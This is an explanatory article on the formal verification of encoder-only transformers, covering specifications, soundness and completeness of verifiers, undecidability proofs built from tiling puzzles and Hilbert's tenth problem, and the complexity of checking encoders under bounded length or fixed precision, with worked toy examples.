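# Formal verification of encoder-only transformers: what can be proved, what cannot, and how interpretability compares

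## What it means to prove something about an encoder

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors and mixes those vectors through attention. An encoder-only transformer (an encoder) processes its whole input at once and returns a label or a score. Text classifiers in the style of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, work this way, as do vision transformers, which take image patches instead of words. Most chatbots use decoder-only transformers, which generate text one token at a time and let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

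Formal verification of an encoder means proving that a stated property holds on every input in a stated set. Testing checks only a sample of those inputs, so it can miss violations. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models that generate text, not encoders, and found every leak by running all 4,096 prompts. Thirty combinations of model and secret leaked on at least one prompt. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of those thirty combinations.

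### From tokens to a label

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl et al., 2023) describes the standard architecture in the form theorists use. The input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The encoder looks up a vector for each token (the token embedding) and adds another vector that depends only on the token's position (the position embedding). Without the position embedding, attention would ignore the order of the tokens. The original transformer computed position embeddings from sines and cosines, but theoretical papers often use something simpler, such as the position number itself.

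Then come the layers. Inside an attention head, three matrices turn each vector $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$, including $i$ itself, and gets a score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result is a weighted sum of the values:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W^Q x_i)\cdot(W^K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad a_i=W^O\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,W^V x_j$$

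Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The matrix $W^O$ maps the result back to the dimension of $x_i$. A layer usually has several heads, and the encoder adds their outputs.

Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which makes theorems easier to prove. Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position (unique hard attention) or splits it evenly among the positions that tie for the top score (average hard attention). It may not describe trained models well, though Strobl and colleagues cite work arguing that average hard attention is a realistic approximation.

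The encoder adds $a_i$ to $x_i$. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It applies a linear map, sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU), applies a second linear map, and adds the result to the network's input. Layer normalisation, which comes before or after these steps depending on the variant, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by roughly their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After the last layer, the encoder takes the vector at one position, either the final one or that of a special CLS token at the front, and computes a single score from it. A sigmoid function converts the score to a probability. The encoder accepts the input if the probability is at least one half and rejects it otherwise.

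A toy encoder small enough to calculate by hand illustrates all of this. Its vocabulary has two tokens, K (a key) and V (a value), and its vectors have two coordinates. The token sets the first coordinate, +1 for K and −1 for V, and the position, counted from 0, sets the second. The encoder has one layer with one head and no normalisation, and its output comes from the last position. The head's query is twice the second coordinate, its key is minus the second coordinate, and its value is the first coordinate. All three are single numbers, so $\sqrt{d}=1$.

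The input KV becomes the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 1). At the last position the query is 2, and the keys are 0 and −1. The scores are therefore 0 and −2, and softmax gives the weights $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$ and $0.12$. The weighted sum of the values is $0.88\cdot 1+0.12\cdot(-1)\approx 0.76$. In this toy $W^O$ flips the sign and writes to the first coordinate, which moves from −1 to −1.76. Call that coordinate $u$. The feed-forward network computes $h=\max(0,-u-1)=0.76$ and subtracts it, so $u$ becomes −2.52. The final score is $-u-1=1.52$, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82, and the encoder accepts. The same arithmetic settles every input of at most two tokens:

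| Input | Weighted sum of values | Final score | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.27 | reject |
| V | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.27 | reject |
| KK | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.27 | reject |
| KV | 0.76 | 1.52 | 0.82 | accept |
| VK | −0.76 | −2.76 | 0.06 | reject |
| VV | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.27 | reject |

### Specifications and counterexamples

A proof needs a precise claim. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as an implication: if the input $x$ belongs to a set $\mathcal{X}$, then the output $f(x)$ belongs to a set $\mathcal{Y}$. The two sets together are the specification. A single counterexample, meaning a concrete input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output falls outside $\mathcal{Y}$, disproves the claim.

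For the toy encoder, a natural specification is that it accepts an input only if a V immediately follows every K. The table proves this for inputs of one or two tokens, because the only accepted input is KV. But the encoder also accepts KKV, which violates the specification because the first K is followed by another K. At the third position, the query is 4, the keys are 0, −1 and −2, and softmax puts 98% of the weight on the first token. The weighted sum is almost exactly 1, the final score is 2.00 and the probability is 0.88. The head attends to the first token, which is the same as the previous token only in two-token inputs.

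### Soundness and completeness

A verifier takes a model and a specification and answers "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Two virtues matter:

- A verifier is **sound** if the property really does hold whenever the answer is "holds".
- A verifier is **complete** if, whenever the property holds, the answer is "holds", and it arrives after finitely many steps.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, but hard to achieve together. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound because it never wrongly answers "holds", and one that always answers "holds" is complete because it misses no true property. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, compares the first program to a bank that stops all fraud by refusing every card payment. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They enclose each nonlinear operation between linear bounds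 (a linear relaxation), and if the bounds are too loose, they answer "unknown" for a true property.

Papers word the same definitions of soundness and completeness differently, depending on what they count as a positive. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explanations with formal guarantees, glosses soundness as "no false positives" and completeness as "no false negatives", where a positive is a certified property, meaning one that a sound method has proved. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reverses this, with sound verification preventing false negatives, because it counts an alarm as a positive. Meyer advises against talking about positives and negatives at all, because swapping what counts as desirable swaps soundness with completeness.

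Other differences are more substantial. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts an algorithm as sound only if its counterexamples are genuine and its proofs are valid. Liu and colleagues define completeness twice in one survey. Their introduction requires only that the algorithm recognise every property that holds, while a later chapter also forbids it to answer "unknown" or falsely report a violation. A sound verifier that confirms every true property and answers "unknown" to every false one is therefore complete only by the introduction's definition, although a user who knew this about the verifier could read each "unknown" as "violated". The two bulleted definitions agree with the survey's introduction, and also with *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), apart from the explicit demand for finitely many steps.

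In practice, the field treats a wrong answer as far worse than no answer. At the annual verification competition, a correct result earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Under this scoring, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 94%.

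A verifier that is sound in theory can still be wrong in practice, for two reasons. First, its code can have bugs, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out. Second, proofs usually treat the model as a function on real numbers, while the deployed model rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this difference to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of. The competition had a milder form of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could in principle count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output meets the constraints only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not count the result as evidence against another tool's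 proof.

### Turning claims into a search for one input

Most specifications can be checked by negating them and searching for a counterexample. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example with the function $f(x)=x$ and the claim that $f(x)\ge 1$ for every $x$ within 0.1 of 1. A solver looks for an $x$ in that range where $f(x)<1$. It can find $x=0.99$, so the claim is false.

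Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, apply this to encoders and isolate the underlying question, the satisfiability problem: given an encoder $T$, is there any input that $T$ accepts? One of their two examples is the rule about keys and values, which claims that $T$ accepts only inputs in which a value token immediately follows every key token. The negation is that $T$ accepts some input in which a key is not immediately followed by a value. Proving that no such input exists proves the claim, and finding one (KKV, for the toy) refutes it.

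Strictly, this question is whether $T$ accepts an input *of a certain kind*, while the satisfiability problem is whether an encoder accepts any input. An engineer can turn the first into the second by building the condition into the model. The enlarged encoder runs $T$, also checks whether some key lacks a value, and accepts only if $T$ accepts and the check finds such a key. A head that looks one position ahead does most of the checking, and Sälzer and colleagues construct such heads, though for hard attention and for another purpose. The rule fails for $T$ if and only if the enlarged encoder accepts some input.

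Their other example concerns interpretation. A spam filter accepts legitimate messages and rejects spam, and $E'$ is a set of spam indicators, say three suspicious words. The claim is that these words force rejection, meaning that $T$ rejects every message that contains all three. The negation is that some message contains all three and is accepted. If no such message exists, the words explain the rejection in a strong sense, and the formal literature calls them an abductive explanation. A person would usually want a minimal set, with no superfluous word, and finding one takes only a few more searches of the same type. Adding indicators can only shrink the set of messages to consider, so it is enough to drop each word in turn and check whether the remaining two still force rejection.

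Two of the paper's sentences on these points contain errors. The paper describes the spam claim as certified when some accepted message has all the indicators, but the claim is certified when no accepted message does. The introduction's statement of soundness, read literally, restates completeness. Neither error affects the theorems.

Satisfiability also reduces to verification, and impossibility results depend on this reduction. If a sound and complete verifier can check the specification "$T$ rejects every input", its answer tells us whether $T$ is satisfiable. So if satisfiability is undecidable for some class of encoders, no sound and complete verifier can exist for that class, provided its specification language can express this property. Positive results carry over less readily. Sälzer and colleagues warn that verifying richer specifications may require more computation than deciding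 satisfiability.

The solver searches for a violation of the property, so "satisfiable" (SAT) means that a violation exists and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT) means that the property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe competition files that follow this convention, in which each specification defines a counterexample. *FAME* also uses the convention for explanations, where UNSAT means that the explanation is valid.

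### How hard a question can be

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every instance, but particular instances may still be easy. Meyer gives the example of program termination, which is undecidable in general but which analysers settle correctly for very large classes of programs.

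For decidable problems, complexity classes measure the cost as the instance grows:

- **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the instance.
- **NEXPTIME** is the same idea with an exponential allowance, so both the proof and the check may be exponentially long.
- **EXPSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with exponentially much memory, however long it takes.

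Each class contains the one before it (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025, *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*). A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier.

When an encoder's input length is bounded, a counterexample is a short proof that a specification fails, because it can be checked by running the model once. There is no obvious short proof that no counterexample exists. Feng and Stiller make this asymmetry exact for deterministic language models with bounded prompts. Deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is complete for co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Unless NP and co-NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt, no general scheme of short,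 quickly checkable certificates can cover every safe model. Their models are general programs and decoders, but the same logic applies to encoders, since a single input can refute a specification and a proof has to cover every input.

### Three sets of inputs

How hard "all of them" is depends on the set, and results about encoders fall into three settings.

A specification can cover every finite string over the vocabulary, which is an infinite set. Every deployed model has a maximum input length, but Strobl and colleagues argue that results about unbounded length still matter because the maximum keeps growing and the predicted effects sometimes already appear at short lengths. For example, theory gives reasons to think that transformers cannot recognise whether a symbol occurs an even number of times, and in experiments they failed to learn this for strings of 2 to 50 symbols. When length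 is unbounded, satisfiability can be undecidable. Sälzer and colleagues prove this for encoders with average hard attention, and *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows it for two-layer softmax models without position embeddings.

**Bounded length.** The specification covers every string of at most $n$ tokens. This set is finite, so in principle a computer can check every string, as in the table for the toy with $n=2$. But a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about $6\times10^{44}$ strings of length ten. A proof for one bound also doesn't guarantee that the property holds for the next. The toy, for example, obeys its rule up to length two and breaks it at length three.

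**A small region around one input.** The specification fixes a single input $x_0$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, and covers every vector $x$ with $\|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon$. The usual claim, local robustness, is that the label stays the same throughout the region. The input length is now fixed, but the region contains infinitely many points, so they cannot be checked one by one. For images, the region represents small changes to the pixels. For text, it usually surrounds the embeddings, and most points in it correspond to no token. A counterexample may therefore be something nobody could type, but a proof still covers every real substitution whose embedding lies inside the region.

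For the toy encoder, we can calculate the answer exactly. Suppose the input is KV, the position coordinates are fixed, and the first coordinate of each vector can move by up to 0.1. The attention weights depend only on position, so they stay at 0.88 and 0.12. The lowest final score in the region is 1.17, so the encoder accepts every point in it. The property holds up to a radius of about 0.43 and fails at 0.44. In a trained encoder, the weights change along with the vectors they multiply, which makes the calculation harder.

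## Why no algorithm can decide every question about inputs of any length

Sälzer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable for inputs of any length by starting from a puzzle already known to be undecidable. They turn each instance of the puzzle into an encoder that accepts exactly that instance's solutions, so an algorithm that could decide satisfiability for these encoders could also decide the puzzle.

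### The tiling puzzle

The octant tiling problem is to decide whether there is a triangle, of any size, that can be tiled under the following rules. Row 0 has one tile, row 1 has two, and so on. There are finitely many kinds of tile, with an unlimited supply of each. Two tiles may be placed side by side only if the pair is in a list $H$, and one above the other only if the pair is in a list $V$. The top tile must be a given initial tile, and the last tile of the last row must be a given final tile.

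Suppose there are three kinds of tile, A, B and C, where A is initial and C is final. Let $H$ contain only AB and BC, and let $V$ contain only AA and BB. Row 0 is the single tile A. Only A may stand below A, and only B may follow A, so row 1 is AB. This row does not end in C, so the player must add another. By the same rules, row 2 is ABC, which ends in C and solves the puzzle. There is no other solution, because nothing may stand below C and so no row 3 is possible.

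Other instances are much harder, because a triangle of tiles can record the run of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Successive rows of the triangle hold the tape at successive steps. A triangle is wide enough because a machine that starts at the left end of an empty tape can change at most the first $i$ cells in $i$ steps. Each tile describes three adjacent cells. $H$ ensures that neighbouring tiles agree on the cells they share. $V$ ensures that each row follows from the one above it, which three-cell tiles can capture because a cell's next content depends only on that cell and its two neighbours. With a final tile that stands for a halted machine, the puzzle has a solution exactly when the machine halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm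 can decide for every machine whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide every tiling puzzle.

### An encoder that checks tilings

An encoder reads a string, so Sälzer and colleagues write the triangle row by row. The solution above becomes AABABC. For each puzzle, they construct an encoder that accepts a string if and only if it spells out a correct triangle.

Horizontal neighbours are easy to find because they are next to each other in the string. Vertical neighbours are harder because the distance between them grows with each row. The tile below position 2 is at position 4, and the tile below position 4 is at position 7. The tile below position $i$ in row $r$ is at position $i+r+1$, so the encoder must first work out the row of every tile.

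Besides the number of the tile, the vector at position $i$ contains three values from the position embedding: $i$, the sum $\sigma_i=1+2+\dots+i$, and a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else. Row $r$ begins right after position $\sigma_r$, so a tile's row is the number of sums $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ that are smaller than its position.

Layer 1 counts these sums. At position $i$, its head gives position $j$ the score

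$$-\max\bigl(0,\ \sigma_j-(i-1)\bigr),$$

which is 0 if $\sigma_j$ is smaller than $i$ and negative otherwise. Hard attention splits its weight evenly among the positions that score 0, and there are $r$ of them. The first position is always one of them, so the average of the markers is $1/r$.

Layer 2 turns $1/r$ back into $r$. It gives position $j$ the score $-\lvert j\cdot\tfrac1r-1\rvert$, which is 0 only at $j=r$, and copies $r$ and $\sigma_r$ from there. The column is then $i-1-\sigma_r$. At position 5 of AABABC, for example, the sums 1 and 3 are smaller than 5 and the next sum, 6, is not. The first head attends to positions 1 and 2 and computes $1/2$. The second head attends to position 2, because $2\cdot\tfrac12=1$, and copies the row 2 and the sum 3. The column is $5-1-3=1$. (The printed formulas put the very first tile in row 1 when it belongs in row 0. A correct encoder has to treat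 that tile as a special case, which the marker makes easy.)

Layer 3 has three heads, which attend to the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below. To attend to position $f$, each head gives every position $j$ the score $-\lvert f-j\rvert$. If $f$ lies beyond the end of the string, the last position gets the highest score. This also marks the two ends, because only the first position has itself as its "previous" tile and only the last has itself as its "next". A feed-forward network then compares the tiles and writes 0 for each check that succeeds and 1 for each that fails. $H$ and $V$ are finite lists, so the network can hold them as lookup tables.

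| Position | Tile | Row, column | Checked against $H$ | Checked against $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0, 0 | end of row | A above A |
| 2 | A | 1, 0 | AB | A above A |
| 3 | B | 1, 1 | end of row | B above B |
| 4 | A | 2, 0 | AB | no row below |
| 5 | B | 2, 1 | BC | no row below |
| 6 | C | 2, 2 | end of row | no row below |

The network also checks that the first tile is A, the last tile is C, and the last tile's row and column are equal, which means the triangle is complete.

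In layer 4, a head at the last position averages the checks over the whole string, and the encoder subtracts the sum of these averages from 1. The output is 1 if every check succeeded and smaller if any failed, and the encoder accepts the string only if the output is exactly 1. Replacing the B at position 5 with a C makes three checks fail: AC and CC in row 2, and B above C between the rows. The averages then add up to $3/6$, the output is $1/2$, and the encoder rejects the string.

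Every encoder in this construction has four layers and at most three heads per layer. Only the tile numbers and the lookup tables depend on the puzzle. So the problem remains undecidable even if encoders are limited to four layers and three heads per layer.

The input has to contain a record of the Turing machine's whole run. The encoder checks all the steps of that record in parallel and never runs the machine itself. The undecidable question is whether a correct record exists.

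### What the proof assumes

The construction relies on three features that ordinary encoders lack. It uses average hard attention, which can select one position or average over an exact set of them, while softmax always gives every position some weight. Its position embedding contains sums that grow with the square of the position, while sines and cosines stay between −1 and 1. Each attention score also passes through a small feed-forward network that computes the maximum and the absolute value in the formulas above, while standard attention uses only the scaled dot product.

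Sälzer and colleagues tried to make this class as weak as possible while keeping satisfiability undecidable. The result then also holds for every class that contains these encoders. It doesn't cover softmax encoders, which the paper lists as an open question.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but a second theorem in the paper establishes undecidability even when precision is limited to a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length $n$. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this limit as a common choice among theorists, because with a constant number of bits a head cannot attend evenly to arbitrarily long strings.

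The encoder stays the same, and the proof only has to show that its numbers fit:

- The largest numbers are the sums $\sigma_i$, which are at most $n^2$ and need about $2\log_2 n$ bits.
- Layer 1 has to keep different values of $1/r$ apart. The row $r$ is at most about $\sqrt{2n}$, so neighbouring values differ by at least roughly $1/(2n)$.
- Layer 4 has to notice a single failed check, which leaves an average of at least $1/n$.

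About $\log_2 n$ bits after the binary point, plus a constant, are enough for both kinds of fraction. (The printed proof bounds $r$ by $\sqrt n$, which is slightly too small because a string of seven tokens reaches row 3. A few extra bits fix this.) The paper's formula gives 81 bits for an input of a million tokens. The undecidability result depends on the number of bits growing with the input, because satisfiability becomes decidable once every number has the same fixed width, as the next section explains.

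Logarithmic precision does limit what an encoder can compute on each input. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect proofs that standard encoders with this precision, whether they use softmax or average hard attention, recognise only languages in TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. It lies within polynomial time, and theorists believe it is much smaller. Questions about all inputs can therefore be undecidable even when the encoder has little computing power on each one.

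### Counting is enough

*The Counting Power of Transformers*, by Sälzer and a different group, removes most of these assumptions. Its encoders have no position embedding and no masking (the rule that hides later positions from earlier ones in a decoder), so their output depends only on how often each token occurs, not on the order of the tokens.

Their attention is also uniform. All queries and keys are zero, so all scores tie and each head takes a plain average over the input. Softmax and average hard attention give identical weights in that case, so the construction is exactly a softmax encoder.

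Plain averages are enough to multiply. Suppose the input has $N$ tokens, including an end marker that occurs once, and let $x$ and $z$ stand for the number of x tokens and z tokens. Each token's vector has one coordinate per kind of token, which is 1 for its own kind and 0 for the others. Averaging the x coordinate over the input gives $x/N$, and every position now holds this number. Next, a feed-forward network keeps the number at the z positions and erases it elsewhere. It does this by computing

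$$\max\bigl(0,\ \tfrac{x}{N}-(1-u)\bigr),$$

where $u$ is 1 at a z and 0 at any other token. Exactly $z$ positions now hold $x/N$ and the rest hold 0, so a second average gives $xz/N^2$.

In this way, two layers can compute any quadratic polynomial in the token counts divided by $N^2$. The end marker has a count of 1, so multiplying by it gives the linear and constant terms the same denominator. Dividing by $N^2$ doesn't change the sign, so the encoder can test whether a polynomial $p$ is positive. It can also test whether $p$ is zero because counts are whole numbers, so $p=0$ exactly when $1-p$ and $1+p$ are both positive. Feed-forward networks combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". With more layers, the encoder can handle polynomials of higher degree. The paper calls the resulting properties semialgebraic counting properties and proves that average hard attention without position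 embeddings can express no others.

The tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list was to find a method to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. There is also no such method if the solutions have to be non-negative, as token counts do.

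Consider the equation $x^3=y^2+2$. Its cube is one multiplication too many for two layers, so a new token z takes the place of $x^2$, and the equation becomes two quadratic ones:

$$z-x^2=0,\qquad xz-y^2-2=0.$$

The encoder for this pair accepts a string if its counts solve both equations. Take a string with three x's, five y's and nine z's in any order. With the end marker, $N=18$ and $N^2=324$. The first layer computes the averages $3/18$, $5/18$ and $9/18$. The second layer computes the products:

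| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| $z$ (times the end marker) | 9/324 |
| $x^2$ | 9/324 |
| $xz$ | 27/324 |
| $y^2$ | 25/324 |
| 2 (times the end marker squared) | 2/324 |

Both equations hold, since $9-9=0$ and $27-25-2=0$, so the encoder accepts. If one z is missing, $z-x^2=-1$, the test for $1+p>0$ fails, and the encoder rejects. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the 17th century that $x=3$, $y=5$ is the only solution in positive whole numbers, and later mathematicians proved him right. So this encoder accepts only the 1,361,360 orderings of those seventeen tokens.

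Every polynomial equation can be rewritten as quadratic equations like this one, with one new variable for each multiplication. The resulting encoder accepts some input if and only if the original equation has a solution. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable even for softmax encoders with two layers, one head per layer and no position embedding, which answers a question the tiling paper left open. The newer paper also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can be converted into softmax transformers.

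The argument depends on the second layer. With a single layer of average hard attention and no position embedding, an encoder can only combine linear inequalities between counts, and an algorithm can decide whether those inequalities have a solution. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues leave the case of a single softmax layer open.

These encoders still differ from deployed ones. The proof needs exact fractions, although their numerators and denominators need only logarithmically many bits. Neither paper's construction includes layer normalisation, and Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that this step can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how one models it.

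An experiment by Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also gives some evidence on whether training produces encoders that count in nonlinear ways. They trained small softmax encoders without position embeddings to decide whether the number of b's in a string is at most the $k$-th power of the number of a's, with $k$ from 1 to 5. The best models classified at least 99% of test strings correctly at lengths up to 500, and at least 94% at lengths from 501 to 1,000. For large $k$, though, the task is easier than it looks. With $k=5$, a string of up to 1,000 tokens can break the rule only if it contains at most three a's, so a model can do well by using a few fixed thresholds on the counts, without computing fifth powers. The undecidability proof also requires exact counting, which a model that is right 99% of the time does not do.

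### What the theorems leave possible

Both results rule out only a sound and complete method for the whole class, and much else remains possible.

If an encoder accepts at least one string, a program can eventually find one by running the encoder on all strings in order of length. But no algorithm can confirm, for every encoder that rejects all strings, that it does so. Every sound verifier therefore fails to certify some encoder that rejects everything. Improving the verifier to handle that encoder still leaves another that it cannot certify.

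It also follows that no computable formula can give, for every encoder, the length at which the search can stop. If one existed, a program could try every string up to that length and answer "none" if it found nothing. Passing tests up to length 1,000, or up to any length calculated from the model, therefore does not prove in general that longer inputs are safe.

People can still prove things about individual encoders. Change the 2 in the example to a 5, so that the equation becomes $x^3=y^2+5$. The new encoder differs from the old one in a single constant, and it accepts nothing at all. No amount of testing would establish this, but a short argument does. If $x$ were even, $y^2$ would leave remainder 3 on division by 8, which no square does. So $x$ is odd and $y$ is even, and it follows that $x$ is one more than a multiple of 4. Now write the equation as

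$$y^2+4=(x-1)(x^2+x+1).$$

The factor $x^2+x+1$ is three more than a multiple of 4, so it has a prime factor of the same form. Such a prime can divide $y^2+2^2$, a sum of two squares, only if it divides both $y$ and 2. The prime is odd, so it doesn't divide 2, and there is no solution. A verifier that could find such arguments would certify this encoder for inputs of every length, though the theorems imply that it would fail to certify some others.

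A sound method that sometimes answers "unknown" is also compatible with both results. Sälzer and colleagues say this and note that the transformer verifiers they cite, from 2019 to 2021, are all incomplete. Such a method could even give a definite answer for every spam filter anyone ever trains, as long as it answers "unknown" for some other encoder in the class. The proofs construct hard encoders but don't establish how often training produces one.

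The results apply only when inputs can be of any length, so they don't cover local robustness or specifications that cap the length. The next section examines how much computation it takes to check these.

### Models that generate intermediate steps

An encoder passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops, so we can find out what it does with a particular input by running it. A decoder that uses chain of thought generates intermediate tokens before it answers, appending each new token to its input and running again. Without a limit on the number of tokens, it may never stop, and even whether it ever accepts one given input can be undecidable.

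*Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) showed that softmax decoders can compute everything a Turing machine can. The decoders do this by simulating counter machines, which are as powerful as Turing machines. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers, adds to or subtracts from them, and tests them for zero. Each token the decoder generates names one step of the machine. The decoder works out a counter's current value by using attention to count how often each kind of step has occurred so far, then adding up the effects.

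Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that tests whether a string contains an even number of a's, a property that transformers struggle to learn when they must answer immediately. The machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from the number of a's and accepts if it reaches 0. Given aaaa, the decoder generates "subtract" (2 left), "subtract" (0 left) and "accept". Given aaa, it generates "subtract" twice and reaches −1. No rule applies to a negative number, so it rejects.

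Jiang and colleagues prove that counting alone is not enough to recognise palindromes. They therefore add relative positional encodings, which adjust each attention score according to the pair of positions involved. With these encodings, softmax decoders can recognise every language that a Turing machine can recognise.

In the proofs about encoders, the input must contain the record of a computation, and undecidability arises only when a question covers all possible inputs. A decoder with intermediate steps produces that record itself. Sälzer and colleagues left encoder-decoder models out of their analysis for this reason, since nearly every formal question about those models is easily seen to be undecidable.

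What such a decoder can compute depends on how many steps it may take. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that decoders with average hard attention and logarithmic precision recognise exactly the languages decidable in polynomial time if the number of intermediate tokens is at most polynomial in the input length. They also note that real transformers have a fixed context window, for example 256,000 tokens. A decoder cannot keep generating new text forever within such a window.

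## What bounded length and finite precision buy

The undecidability proofs require unlimited input length and growing precision, and deployed encoders have neither. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and the chips that run it store each number in a fixed number of bits. A cap on length alone makes satisfiability decidable. Fixed-width arithmetic also makes it decidable, provided the position embedding meets a certain condition. In both cases, deciding satisfiability still takes an enormous amount of computation in the worst case.

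### A cap on the length

Trying every input up to the length cap is possible only in principle. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, which gives $30{,}522^{512}\approx10^{2296}$ inputs of full length. A computer testing a trillion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than $10^{30}$.

Brute force shows only that an algorithm exists. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) determined how hard the problem is when input length is bounded, and their answer depends on how the bound is written. Complexity theory measures the time or memory an algorithm needs relative to the length of the written instance, and the number 512 takes 512 strokes in unary but ten digits in binary.

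Satisfiability is NP-complete when the cap on string length is written in unary. A procedure can guess a string and run the encoder on it, and the run takes polynomial time because the string is no longer than the written cap. When the cap is written in binary, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The same procedure works, but the string can be exponentially longer than the instance, so the run can take exponential time.

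For hard instances, Sälzer and colleagues use the tiling puzzle again, now with a limit on the size of the triangle. A simpler construction also shows why the unary problem is NP-hard. Take a logical formula such as

$$(x_1\ \text{or}\ x_2)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not}\ x_1\ \text{or}\ x_3).$$

Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula of this kind is the standard NP-complete problem. An encoder can read a choice as a string of T's and F's, one per variable. Its position embedding has a separate coordinate for each position, and a feed-forward network writes a 1 into coordinate $i$ if token $i$ is T. An attention head then averages over the whole input, which collects all the values at the last position. For the string TFT, it computes $(\tfrac13,0,\tfrac13)$. A second feed-forward network checks each clause and whether the string has the right length. The encoder's size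 is polynomial in the size of the formula, and it accepts some string exactly when the formula has a solution.

The unary version is closer to practice. BERT stores a learned vector for each of its 512 positions, so the model's description is already longer than the length cap written in unary. The unary version is also more hopeful, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems require exponential time, and solvers routinely settle large instances of them. For NEXPTIME-hard problems, known theorems rule out any polynomial-time algorithm.

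### Fixed-width numbers without a cap

Suppose that inputs can again have any length but every number has only $b$ bits. There are still infinitely many inputs, so a search for an accepted input needs a length at which it can stop. Sälzer and colleagues prove that such a length exists if the position embedding is periodic, meaning positions $i$ and $i+p$ have the same embedding for some fixed $p$. If an encoder of this kind accepts at least one string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. Results of this type are called small-word properties.

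A long input contains a lot of repetition. Two positions with the same token and the same position embedding start with the same vector. Without a mask, both attend to the whole input, so their attention scores are the same and they leave the first layer with the same vector. The same happens in every later layer. With $m$ tokens in the vocabulary, the positions of any input therefore fall into at most $mp$ groups, and all positions in a group have identical vectors in every layer.

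The sums that the heads compute are limited as well. Suppose a head adds its terms from left to right, so that every partial sum has $b$ bits. After each token, write down all the partial sums, the groups that have occurred so far, and the current place within the period. Only finitely many such records are possible. If the same record comes up twice, we can delete the tokens in between. The deleted stretch has a length divisible by $p$, so the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, and every sum comes out as before. The vectors after the first layer therefore stay the same, then those after the second, and so on up to the output. (The last token has to stay, because the output comes from there.)

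For example, suppose an encoder with period 2 reads 10,000 a's followed by a b. Its one head adds up a value of 1 for each a and counts positions. Both totals have 8 bits and stop at 255, so neither changes after the 255th a. The record after 256 a's is the same as the record after 10,000, so the encoder gives the same answer whether 256 or 10,000 a's come before the b.

After all such deletions, no record repeats, so the string can be no longer than the number of possible records. This bound is finite but too large for testing every string up to that length. For example, an encoder with a two-token vocabulary, period 2, one layer, one head, one-dimensional values and 8-bit numbers has four groups. Each group needs an 8-bit sum and an 8-bit count, for a total of 64 bits. Four more bits record which groups have occurred, and one records the place within the period. A record therefore takes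 69 bits, and the bound is $2^{69}$, or about $6\times10^{20}$ tokens.

It does, however, place satisfiability in NEXPTIME, because a procedure can guess a string of at most exponential length and run the encoder on it in exponential time.

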